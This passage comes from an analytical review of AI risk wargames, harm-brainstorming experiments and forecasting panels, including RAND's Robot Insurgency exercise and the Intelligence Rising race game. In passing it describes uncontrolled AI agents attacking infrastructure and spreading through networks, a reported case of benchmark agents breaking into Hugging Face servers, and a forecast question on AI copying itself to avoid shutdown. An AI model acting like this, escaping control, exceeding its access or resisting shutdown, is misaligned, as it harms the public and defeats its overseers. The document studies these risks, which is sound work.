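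RAND uses several scenarios in the series. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions with one of them, Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world, for reasons nobody understands.

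Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks. Because the United States could hardly do both at once, participants wanted a faster way to trace attacks by AI agents. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached.

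Every group discussed the attacker's identity, as expected, since RAND's designers had withheld it and asked about it. It is more informative that the possible answers led to incompatible plans. Someone writing a scenario alone usually knows who the attacker is from the start, and may never notice how much the response depends on knowing.

The four groups raised some points in common and others separately.

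| Point that participants raised | Groups that raised it |
|---|---|
| The response depends on who carried out the attack | 4 |
| The government may be unable to shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale | 4 |
| A response to a rogue AI would need cooperation with other countries, including China | 4 |
| The public's reaction could help or hinder the response | 2 |
| The AI agents may have compromised the communications network | 1 |

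The last point matters because all four groups recommended responses that required coordination with companies and foreign governments, but only one noticed that the telephones and networks they would need might no longer be safe to use. The organisers would have dropped this point if they had kept only those that most groups raised.

Repeating an exercise with different groups makes it more likely that at least one will notice a given problem. If each group independently has a 0.25 chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 0.68 with four groups and 0.90 with eight.

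The four groups weren't equivalent, however. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. All 11 people in the last session had government experience, compared with one of the 12 in the third. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the suggested responses between sessions. Differences between groups may therefore come from who took part or what they read, and a point may be missing only because a notetaker didn't record it.

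### How a game of Intelligence Rising works

Nobody plays China in RAND's exercise, so participants can discuss how China might react but can't be surprised by what it does. Other organisers include rivals as players. In a role-play described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants played US agencies and foreign powers, including China, during a suspected loss of control at an AI laboratory. The institute gives few details of what the teams did to each other.

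Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) is based on 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players form teams that represent the governments of the United States and China and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything its members think of, and decides how to use its capacity for AI research. Teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen, and they can keep some secret.

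The facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and scores for each team's budget and military, diplomatic and cyber strength. A fixed chart shows which advances in AI lead to which others. "Radically transformative AI", at the top of the chart, would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

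Most games had 8 to 12 players, though those at conferences had 20 to 60. The players generally knew more about AI than the public does. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

The published patterns come from the three people who ran the games. They had filled in a form after 17 of the 43 games, and a colleague who had not run any reminded each of them what they had written. Each then separately listed answers to three questions, about lessons for policymakers, recurring events, and changes in their own views. Together they grouped these answers on a virtual board, and the study mainly reports this shared result.

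Several harmful patterns recurred across games. Teams often stole each other's AI research. Companies urged governments to take safety seriously but left their own safety work until late in the game. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, might fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

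A preprint of the study, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), adds that no team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Games tended to end better when governments coordinated or when players paused development early enough to check that the systems were safe.

### Routes that need more than one actor

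Role-play can show how choices that each side can defend lead to harm from an AI system. In the scenario of an attack by the runner-up, an American company is about to deploy a very powerful system. The Chinese government fears that it will never catch up, so it attacks the company's data centres, and the attack destroys some of the company's safety research. Expecting another attack, the company deploys what it has left as quickly as possible. The system turns out to be unsafe, and this is the first point at which it causes any harm.

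One person could write this scenario, but would have to decide both that China attacks and how the company responds. The writer also knows what each side intends, so it takes some effort to make either side misread the other. In the game, players misread each other because they keep their plans secret. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players were often shocked to learn near the end that a rival had stolen the work they had spent the whole game on. The AI Impacts workshop relied on a reader to ask whether the US government would do something at that point in a story, whereas in a role-play someone plays the government.

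Several cautious actors can also create a large risk together. In many games, more than one team reaches radically transformative AI on the final turn. Each team rolls separately for safety, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe. If three systems each have an independent 0.8 chance of being safe, the probability that all three are safe is 0.8³, or about 0.51. The combined risk is therefore about 49 percent, even though each system's own risk is 20 percent.

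The grid company could look for such routes by inviting someone to play the operator of the neighbouring region. When the faulty update starts to spread, the neighbour disconnects the two networks to protect her own customers. But the company was counting on power from her region to restart its grid. None of the four original routes included a neighbour, because each writer was thinking only about the company.

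The evidence that players learn to see such routes is weak. The facilitators had the impression that many players came away more humble about planning after other teams thwarted their plans. Nobody has compared the routes players found with those that similar people found when writing alone.

Role-play also gives more weight to the actors that players represent. Intelligence Rising focuses on large companies, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that this underplayed the start-ups that later led much of AI development. Players also resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future, which may have been good judgement or a failure of imagination.

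Even the actors represented by a player may be portrayed inaccurately. Most players came from Europe or the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. In the games, China usually behaved at least as responsibly as the United States on AI safety. This is much stronger evidence of how a mostly Western group of players imagines the Chinese government than of what that government would do.

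### The objection that the outcomes are designed in

The patterns in Intelligence Rising may come from the people who made it. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, co-wrote the study and supplied the memories it draws on. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators steer the stories, partly without meaning to. The three also recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks and shared lessons with each other between games, so their accounts aren't independent.

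The objection is stronger for some patterns than for others, because the rules leave players more choice in some places.

| Pattern | What the designers set | What the players decide |
|---|---|---|
| Governments react too late | Companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early | Whether to act early |
| US elections upset agreements | Every two turns, a dice roll helps decide who is president | How the new president behaves |
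| The runner-up attacks the leader | Teams have victory conditions and the means to attack | Whether to attack |
| Parties break a treaty | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply | Whether to comply |
| China's government and its technology company act as one | They are separate teams | Whether to work together |

The designers chose the first pattern deliberately, so seeing it again in the games adds little evidence about real governments. The last pattern is harder to explain in this way. Players on the two Chinese teams spent most of their turns at the same table although nobody had told them to, and although the facilitator had presented them as separate. (They may still have been acting out what they already believed about China.)

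The refusal to delay deployment falls between these cases. The facilitator offered a delay and the players declined it, including many who knew about the dangers of AI. But the game had victory conditions, and people who want to win may take risks with an imaginary world that they wouldn't take with the real one. The way a game represents violence could have a similar effect. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by Emery that players are more likely to escalate in very abstract, computer-assisted wargames because these hide the human and moral consequences. If this is right, a player who sees an army as a number may attack too readily. Organisers could test both explanations by changing the victory conditions, or describing the casualties in detail, in a randomly chosen half of the games.

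The facilitator's rulings may also explain the patterns. Stephen Downes-Martin, who studies wargames, calls the referee "the dominant player", because whoever decides how moves turn out controls what everyone else experiences.

In *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Epstein (2026) measured how much referees' rulings can vary. The test used nine games about a real incident from July 2026, in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. The players followed a script, AI systems acted as referees, and the dice rolls stayed the same. Epstein varied which AI system acted as referee and how the referee set the number that each roll had to reach.

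Running the same referee a second time changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes when it could adjust a figure from a rulebook, and 14 to 16 percent when it set the figure without one. The games averaged 42 actions each, so one to three outcomes changed per game with the rulebook and about six or seven without it.

Totals can hide changes in individual outcomes. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. One of the exercise's published findings rested on just 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed every time Epstein repeated a referee's run.

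These results don't show which rulings were right, and human facilitators may be more or less consistent than AI systems. The scripted players also couldn't respond to a changed ruling. Live players would, so one different decision early on could change the rest of the game. This is a reason to trust patterns that recur across many games more than those that rest on a few. The claim that parties usually break their treaties, for example, comes from the small number of games in which they agreed to slow AI development or carry it out jointly.

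Memory is a separate problem because the facilitators had no forms for 26 of the 43 games. Suppose, for example, that 12 games, or 28 percent, had a dramatic attack. If facilitators remember nine in ten of those games but only half of the quiet ones, they will recall about 11 with an attack and 15 or 16 without. Attacks will then seem to happen in 41 percent of games, even if the facilitators remember those games accurately.

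The best reply to the objection is that a game can be useful without measuring how often something happens. If players find a believable way for a treaty to collapse, a government can examine each step of it, however much the rules led players to it. The objection is still serious for claims that something "usually" or "almost always" happens, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues make frequently.

Organisers can also reduce the problem by recording the reason for each ruling and stating how many rulings support each conclusion, as Epstein recommends. Some wargame designers rotate referees, or have several people estimate the odds separately, reveal their estimates at the same time and use the median. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to build their own games about AI and compare the results, which would help separate the designers' influence from the players' behaviour.

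RAND already has a notetaker at every session, so its findings depend less on memory. It also plans to change the scenario in ways that could test its conclusions. In one possible version, the committee can quickly identify the attacker. If its members then agree on a response, uncertainty about the attacker probably caused their earlier disagreement. If they still disagree, Smith and colleagues will have to look for another explanation.

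## Controlled studies of how people anticipate harms from AI

Most workshops and games about AI risk have no comparison group, but a few researchers have run experiments in which some participants get help in looking for harms and others don't. In one experiment the help was a pair of short stories, and in another it was an AI assistant. Both experiments were small, and they measured success in different ways.

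### Failures that people notice and failures they miss

A survey of 960 people in the United States gives some idea of where people need help anticipating harms from AI. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, drawing on reported incidents, and randomly assigned participants to them. In one, a user cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for a nut-free recipe, and Waso suggests one that includes a cereal with nuts. In another, a bored user asks for fun places nearby and receives a real person's name, address and phone number.

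The scenarios covered 12 failure modes, which are recurring ways an AI system, or the people who build, release or use it, can cause harm. Eight specialists checked which failure mode each scenario illustrated.

Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a system's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that come from how developers design and release a system, such as improper collection and use of data. Li and colleagues conclude that someone can be good at using these tools without knowing how their development can cause harm. They also cite a study by Tolsdorf and colleagues, whose participants thought most risks from chatbots were unlikely, apart from unhelpful answers and misinformation.

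Pooling people's lists does little to correct a blind spot that nearly everybody shares. Suppose only one person in 50 would think of a certain failure in the training data. A group of five would have a 10 percent chance of listing it, and even a group of 20 would have only a 33 percent chance. In the grid example, the agents might postpone work on old power lines because their supplier trained them on repair records from companies with much newer equipment. None of the four participants wrote this down, and four more engineers probably wouldn't either, but one person who had worked with training data might.

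The survey's 12 failure modes come from an earlier list of 14. Li and colleagues left out heavy use of resources because it rarely shows up in a single conversation with a chatbot, so the survey had no scenario for someone worried mainly about AI's electricity use. Members of the public may also miss harms that people who attend expert workshops would see.

### Stories as a prompt for individuals

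Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, tested whether stories help people think of harms. They randomly assigned 45 people, mostly students and professionals in technical fields, to three conditions of 15 each. Everyone had a short tutorial and then completed part of a model card, a document that describes an AI system's purpose, benefits and risks. Participants described at least two good uses and at least two bad ones, stating who uses the system, what information it receives, what it does and what happens as a result. For the bad uses, they also suggested ways to prevent the harm, so each of these answers resembled a very short scenario with a barrier.

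One group went straight from the tutorial to the task. A second group first read two stories about the same health product, one in which it helped and one in which it did harm. In one example of a harmful story, a therapist trusts software that classifies a student's smile as a sign of good mental health, and so doesn't ask the questions that would have revealed the student's distress. Each participant in the third group spent about 15 minutes discussing the stories in an online room with an AI moderator and two AI experts, and no other humans.

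| | No stories | Stories only | Stories and AI discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms described | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm that came up | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the three most common types | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Shannon entropy, in bits | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |
| Equivalent number of equally used types | 5 | 8 | 13 |

The three groups described almost the same number of harms, but the mix of harms differed greatly. Without stories, people wrote mostly about damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and invasion of privacy. People mentioned cultural harms, political harms and violence that technology makes easier only after the AI discussion.

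Shannon entropy measures how evenly answers spread over the available types. If pᵢ is the share of answers that belong to type i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy in bits (H) is easier to interpret when converted to 2^H, the number of equally used types that would produce the same entropy. Suppose that eight people each name one cause of a blackout. If two people name each of four causes, H is 2 bits, which converts to 4 types. If five people name a cyberattack and the other three each name a different cause, the group has still named four causes, but H falls to 1.55 bits, or about 2.9 types, because most people named the same one. In the experiment, entropies of 2.33, 2.93 and 3.70 bits convert to about 5, 8 and 13 types.

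Some of the 13 could be an artefact of the sorting, because the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Four of the 17 types in the third group each come from a single answer, but removing those answers still leaves the equivalent of about 11 types, so the difference doesn't depend on them.

The reported significance tests are less convincing. Zhao and colleagues give t values as large as 686, which no experiment with 15 people per group could normally produce. Values this large suggest that the test treated repeated random samples from the same answers as new data, which can make almost any difference look certain if enough samples are drawn.

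It is also unclear whether each person thought more broadly. Zhao and colleagues calculated entropy from the combined answers of all 15 people in a group, and each person described only four or five harms on average. The stories may have led each person to consider more kinds of harm, and may also have led different people to consider different kinds, since participants read about one of three products: software that reads emotions from a face, a device that listens to older people with dementia, and an app that estimates carbohydrates from photos of meals. Both effects are equally useful for a pooled list, but only the first helps a person working alone.

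The stories could also have supplied some of the answers. The instructions for generating them specified cases in which an AI system misunderstands somebody's identity, background or needs. After reading the stories, people described stereotyping seven times, compared with two in the group without stories, and systems that overlook whole social groups four times, compared with none. In the third group, the AI characters asked questions and the website showed "what if" prompts about bias and misuse. Similarly, in the classroom study, students' later concerns matched the questions on their impact assessment forms. Researchers could separate the effect of the story format from the effect of the content by giving another group the same points as a plain list.

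Zhao and colleagues measured the breadth of the harms people named because they wanted to encourage early reflection. They did not assess whether the harms were likely, severe or correctly described, and they don't claim that a wider range means more accurate foresight. At the grid company, one person might name a cyberattack, a solar storm, a strike and squirrel damage, while a colleague names four ways the agents could misread a sensor. The colleague's list is narrower but may include the failure that happens.

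### AI assistance for teams

Earlier AI tools for this work were built for one person at a time. Farsight (2024), for example, used a language model to help people who were writing prompts for a new AI application. It showed them a branching diagram of who the application might affect and what could go wrong. This raised questions about stakeholders while developers were building a prototype, when they might otherwise have thought only about whether the prompt worked.

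Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, found eight studies of such tools, but none of the tools had been designed for team discussion. So they built an assistant for teams and tested it with 54 people in ten in-person workshops in Cambridge, Oxford and London. Each team of four to seven people met for an hour and 45 minutes and played developers at the company that made the system they were assessing. Six teams considered a chatbot companion that offers emotional support, and four considered a system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants.

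Teams used one of three methods. Those with a futures wheel assumed that the system had become mainstream and worked outwards through three rings of consequences. Those using empathy mapping chose two people whom the system would affect, one easy to relate to and one not, and wrote down what each would see, say, do, hear, think and feel. The remaining teams, all of which considered the chatbot, brainstormed freely on a blank online whiteboard. For every combination of system and method, one team had the assistant and one didn't.

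In the futures wheel, a team added a consequence only if every member found it plausible, which could exclude unusual risks. If each of five people independently has a 0.8 chance of accepting a sound but surprising risk, the chance that all five accept it is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The rule is stricter than a majority vote, although a good explanation can change a sceptic's mind.

### What teams used the assistant for

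All teams went through three stages, which Govers and colleagues call ideate, converge and decide. In the converge stage, teams sorted their ideas into benefits, risks and neutral effects, added related ideas and grouped them, but they didn't have to discard any or settle on one scenario.

In the first stage, most teams wanted to produce their own ideas before they asked for help. Govers and colleagues had learned this in five earlier workshops with 28 other people, where a first version of the assistant posted suggestions every few minutes. Participants found the interruptions intrusive, and one called them "patronising". The final version responded only when asked and could give a hint of three to five words about an area the team had neglected. Teams turned to it mainly when they ran out of ideas or time.

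Teams used the assistant more in the second stage, especially to group similar notes. It could also look up real incidents related to a risk, such as romance fraud involving relationship chatbots, which made the danger more concrete. In the third stage, teams proposed ways to prevent or reduce each risk, and the assistant could suggest more when time was short. But one participant reported that people under pressure became "less critical of what the tool said".

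Overall, fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the assistant. The risks it suggested were mostly about the law or what a model can do, while people more often described risks that develop over time or run through a whole social system. The engineer's route in the grid example develops over time, as wear builds up on lines that nobody repairs. A team that relied on such an assistant might easily miss it.

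### Results for the chatbot and the kidney system

Govers and colleagues recruited 90 people online who used AI at least three times a week and worked in law or AI engineering. Each idea went to five of them, who scored its plausibility, likelihood, uniqueness (whether it was specific to this use of AI), novelty (from mundane to imaginative) and how easy it was to engage with or apply. They also rated the size of each benefit, the severity of each risk and the effectiveness of each barrier.

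| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits listed | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Barriers listed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Plausibility of risks (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Likelihood of risks (1–7) | 4.83 | 4.40 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Severity of risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
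| Ease of engaging with risks (1–5) | 3.76 | 3.55 | 3.72 | 3.69 |
| Uniqueness of risks (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Novelty of risks (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

For the chatbot, teams with the assistant listed 48 percent more ideas in total. Their risks scored significantly higher on plausibility, likelihood, severity and ease of engagement, but not on uniqueness or novelty. For the kidney system, the only significant gains were in the uniqueness of risks and the effectiveness of barriers. (The paper's text gives the increase in the number of ideas as 22 percent, but the counts in its own results add up to about 41 percent.)

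The totals make the assistant look more useful for finding harms than it was. Only 16 of the 79 additional ideas about the chatbot were risks, and only four of the 40 about the kidney system were. Most of the other chatbot ideas were benefits, and most of the other kidney system ideas were barriers. Extra barriers are useful, but only against risks that someone has already found.

Team size also complicates the comparison. The kidney teams with AI had 14 members in total and those without had 11, so the assisted teams listed fewer risks per person (3.3 against 3.8). Output doesn't grow in proportion to team size, partly because only one person can talk at a time. But the assisted teams' lead of four risks is too small to rely on when they had three more people.

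The result for the chatbot is harder to dismiss because the groups were nearly equal in size, with 15 people using the assistant and 14 working without it. If the assistant supplied less than a quarter of the ideas in those sessions too, people wrote at least 182 of the 242 themselves, or about 12 each, which is about the same as people without it. The assistant probably didn't make people contribute less, though much of the gain may have come from its own suggestions.

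Govers and colleagues suggest that the assistant helps most when a team knows enough to build on its proposals. Most people have used a chatbot, but few know how hospitals allocate kidneys. The explanation is reasonable, and it implies that an assistant may help least where a team most needs outside knowledge. However, the kidney teams also had different members from the chatbot teams and no free-form sessions. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, so a newer model might do better on specialised subjects.

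All these comparisons rest on one workshop per combination. The statistical tests used hundreds of ratings, but ideas from the same team depend on the same few people. One unusually well-informed member could raise every score on a team's list, and the result would look like an effect of the assistant. Ruling this out would require several teams per combination.

The choice of method had no consistent effect either. Risks from empathy mapping were rated the most plausible, severe and novel for the chatbot, but the least severe and novel for the kidney system. Govers and colleagues conclude that the structured methods clearly did better than free brainstorming. The chatbot ratings support this for empathy mapping, but not much for the futures wheel, whose risks scored slightly lower on plausibility than those from the blank whiteboard.

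For the chatbot, the average plausibility of risks fell from 3.69 in the wheel's first ring to 3.55 in the second and 3.32 in the third, and novelty didn't rise to compensate. Raters may have found distant consequences harder to believe because several things have to happen first. A low plausibility score is appropriate if that chain of events is unlikely, but not if the raters couldn't follow it.

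### More confidence after looking for harms

After considering the chatbot, people who had used the assistant were less anxious than those who hadn't (1.77 against 2.47 on a five-point scale) and more confident about assessing its risks (3.80 against 3.03). They were also more comfortable using it or recommending it to a friend or relative (2.74 against 1.97). None of these differences was significant for the kidney system.

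Govers and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it may be one if anxiety had stopped people from thinking clearly. But the purpose of the exercise was to find out what could go wrong, and the assisted teams had just listed more risks, which the raters considered more severe. One participant became more confident after seeing how hard developers try to reduce risks, but the developers in the exercise were the participants themselves. A premortem, by contrast, lowers people's confidence in a plan. Neither change shows that the new level of confidence is correct.

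### Number, range, plausibility and novelty

The experiments measured different outcomes, and a method can improve one without improving another. Stories increased the range of harms people anticipated but hardly changed the number. The AI assistant increased the number of ideas about the chatbot and the plausibility of its risks, but not how novel those risks were.

| Measure | What a higher value means | How it can mislead |
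|---|---|---|
| Number | People listed more ideas | They may have split one risk into several |
| Range | Answers spread more evenly over types | Some types may be irrelevant to the system |
| Plausibility | Raters found the ideas more believable | A familiar or well-written idea is easier to believe |
| Novelty | Raters found the ideas more imaginative | An imaginative risk may never occur |

Range is probably the most useful of these measures for a list of possible routes to harm, because it shows whether people have concentrated on one kind of danger. However, it depends on the categories used. Those in the story experiment leave out environmental harm, although a fuller list in the same paper includes it, so the result can't show that everyone overlooked environmental harm. When a group has to choose one shared scenario, plausibility matters more, preferably judged by someone who knows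 the system.

None of these measures captures coverage, which requires a reference list of harms. Researchers could approximate that list using past incidents. They would choose an AI system that has been in use for several years, describe it to participants as it was before its release, and compare their answers with the incidents that followed. The torpedo experiment on premortems used a similar check. The check would be less reliable if participants had AI assistance, because the incidents may be in the language model's training data, and its answers could then reflect that data rather than foresight.

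### Individuals compared with teams

The survey and the story experiment studied individuals, and the workshops studied teams. None of them compares a team with the pooled list of the same number of people who worked alone. The published figures are a poor basis for that comparison. The chatbot teams without AI listed 5.7 risks per person, and individuals without stories described 4.1 harms each, but the teams had much more time and considered a different system. The teams also wrote short notes, while the individuals wrote out complete cases. In addition, the individuals' total counts a harm once for each person who described it.

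A direct comparison of teams and individuals would need only a modest addition to the workshops. For every team of five, another five people would work alone on the same system for the same amount of time, with the same method and access to the assistant. Raters would then judge the team's list and the five individuals' pooled list without knowing which was which. This would also show whether the assistant helps more when a person has nobody else to talk to, or when a team can correct the assistant's mistakes.

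### Whether AI assistance makes groups more alike

Teams that use the same assistant may end up with similar lists. Govers and colleagues cite two papers on other kinds of creative work whose titles state this concern as a finding: *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025) and *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They argue that ideas in their own study stayed diverse, because teams with AI listed more ideas and these were on average just as unique. But they measured uniqueness by whether an idea is specific to one use of AI. If two teams both wrote that lonely users might come to depend on the chatbot, both would score well despite having the same idea.

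The assistant's design gives some reason for concern because two teams that had missed the same area could easily receive the same hint. Its instructions for hints listed ten areas to check for gaps, including privacy breaches, malicious hackers and economic displacement, and it sorted new risks into six fixed categories.

The story experiment provides a little indirect evidence. Zhao and colleagues repeated it with 150 simulated participants, each a language model instructed to answer as a person of a certain age, background and profession. The simulated group without stories described 151 harms, more than twice as many as the human group, but the harms were less varied, equivalent to only 3.6 equally used types compared with 5 for the humans. The simulated answers were also less varied in the other two conditions. Another model or set of instructions might give a different result, and the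 simulation does not show how people behave when they have an assistant.

A hypothetical example shows why the question matters for coverage. Suppose a system has 100 risks that are hard to spot, and each of four teams independently finds each risk with probability 0.2. An assistant then suggests the same ten risks to every team. In the last row, the teams also rely on the assistant a little too much, so they find each of the other 90 risks with probability 0.15.

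| | Average number on one team's list | Average number on the four lists combined |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 20 | 59 |
| Same ten suggestions to every team | 28 | 63 |
| Same ten suggestions, less independent thought | 23.5 | 53 |

In the second row, each team's list grows by 40 percent, but the combined list grows by only 7 percent. In the third row, every team improves, but the four together do worse. Scoring each team separately, as Govers and colleagues did, would show an improvement in both cases.

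An organiser can reduce this risk by saving each team's list before anyone opens the assistant, or by giving some teams no assistant. The first option fits how most teams in the workshops preferred to work, finishing their own ideas before asking the assistant what they had missed.

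## What agreement on a shared scenario adds: evidence from forecasting panels

A group that adopts one scenario sets aside the others, so the agreement should have some benefit. It might make the group's judgement more accurate, give members a shared set of assumptions for comparing options, show them exactly where they disagree, or make them more likely to act. An exercise can produce any one of these benefits without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

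| Possible gain | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The group's final estimates are closer to what happens than the average of the estimates its members made alone |
| Common reference | When people rate the same options differently, the cause is a difference over the options and not over hidden assumptions |
| Explicit disagreement | Members name a question whose answer would change their estimates, and the estimates change when the answer arrives |
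| Commitment to act | Months later, groups that agreed have done more of what they planned than groups that kept separate views |

Forecasting panels are useful for studying gains in accuracy and explicit disagreement, because participants record numerical forecasts before and after they talk. However, most panels don't produce scenarios.

### A tournament that changed few minds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and biological risks or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. They gave estimates with reasons, discussed them, and could earn money by persuading others.

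The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups differed most over AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants, even the most active, changed their minds.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if they looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, which is easier when nobody will soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

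The format may also have been at fault. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, struggling with hastily written notes and having a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One had wanted to set up calls because comment threads had never changed his beliefs.

Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions. On those questions, the median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. That gain doesn't depend on agreement, since anyone can calculate a median of forecasts from people who have never met. The median still did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

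A median also cannot correct an error that almost everyone shares. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this outcome a probability of 8.6 percent, and superforecasters had given it 2.3 percent. A compromise between the two groups would have been less accurate than the specialists' forecast, which was already much too low.

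The people who did best on these questions disagreed about the long-term risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had anticipated this difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), noting that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find.

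### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people spent April and May 2023 on the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The paper defines such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

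The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put it above 10 percent. The sceptics began by reading the case for concern. Both camps then debated on a forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other camp, during which the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

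| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Sceptics before | Sceptics after | Concerned before | Concerned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because concerned participants lowered their estimates. Six did so, and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to the political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. The project had no comparison group that only followed the news, so the debate itself may have had even less effect than the small change in the table. The sceptics' median rose but their mean fell, so whether they moved towards the other camp depends on the measure.

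Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. In a survey at the end, each camp could list most of the other's best arguments. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out one exception. The concerned camp correctly reported the sceptics' view that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, but the sceptics left out the concerned camp's view that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

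Both camps reasoned that each extra step an outcome requires makes it less likely. They disagreed about which outcome requires many steps, disaster or safety, and which happens by default. A written scenario can't settle this, because an author can describe an equally long route to either. It could make the disagreement visible, though, if each camp had to describe the long route that the other camp thinks is necessary.

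### The questions behind the gap

The project's main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers, usually by 2030, would change people's estimates most. The 2024 scenario workshop used probability questions for a similar purpose, but the collaboration measured how much each crux was worth. If U is the catastrophe and C is a "yes" to the crux,

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

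Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who starts at 25 percent and thinks a crux has a 20 percent chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would lower the estimate to 6.2 percent and a "no" would raise it to 29.7 percent. The participant expects to learn something from the answer, even though the probability-weighted average of the two estimates must equal the starting 25 percent.

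Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on the best of them. The table gives each camp's median for five. (Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't fit the formula exactly.)

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Chance of "yes": concerned | Chance of "yes": sceptics | Risk if yes / if no: concerned | Risk if yes / if no: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
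| Do evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown? | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Do respected alignment researchers change their minds? | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Do major powers go to war? | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Do superforecasters change their minds? | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Do technologies that could cause extinction advance? | 40% | 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

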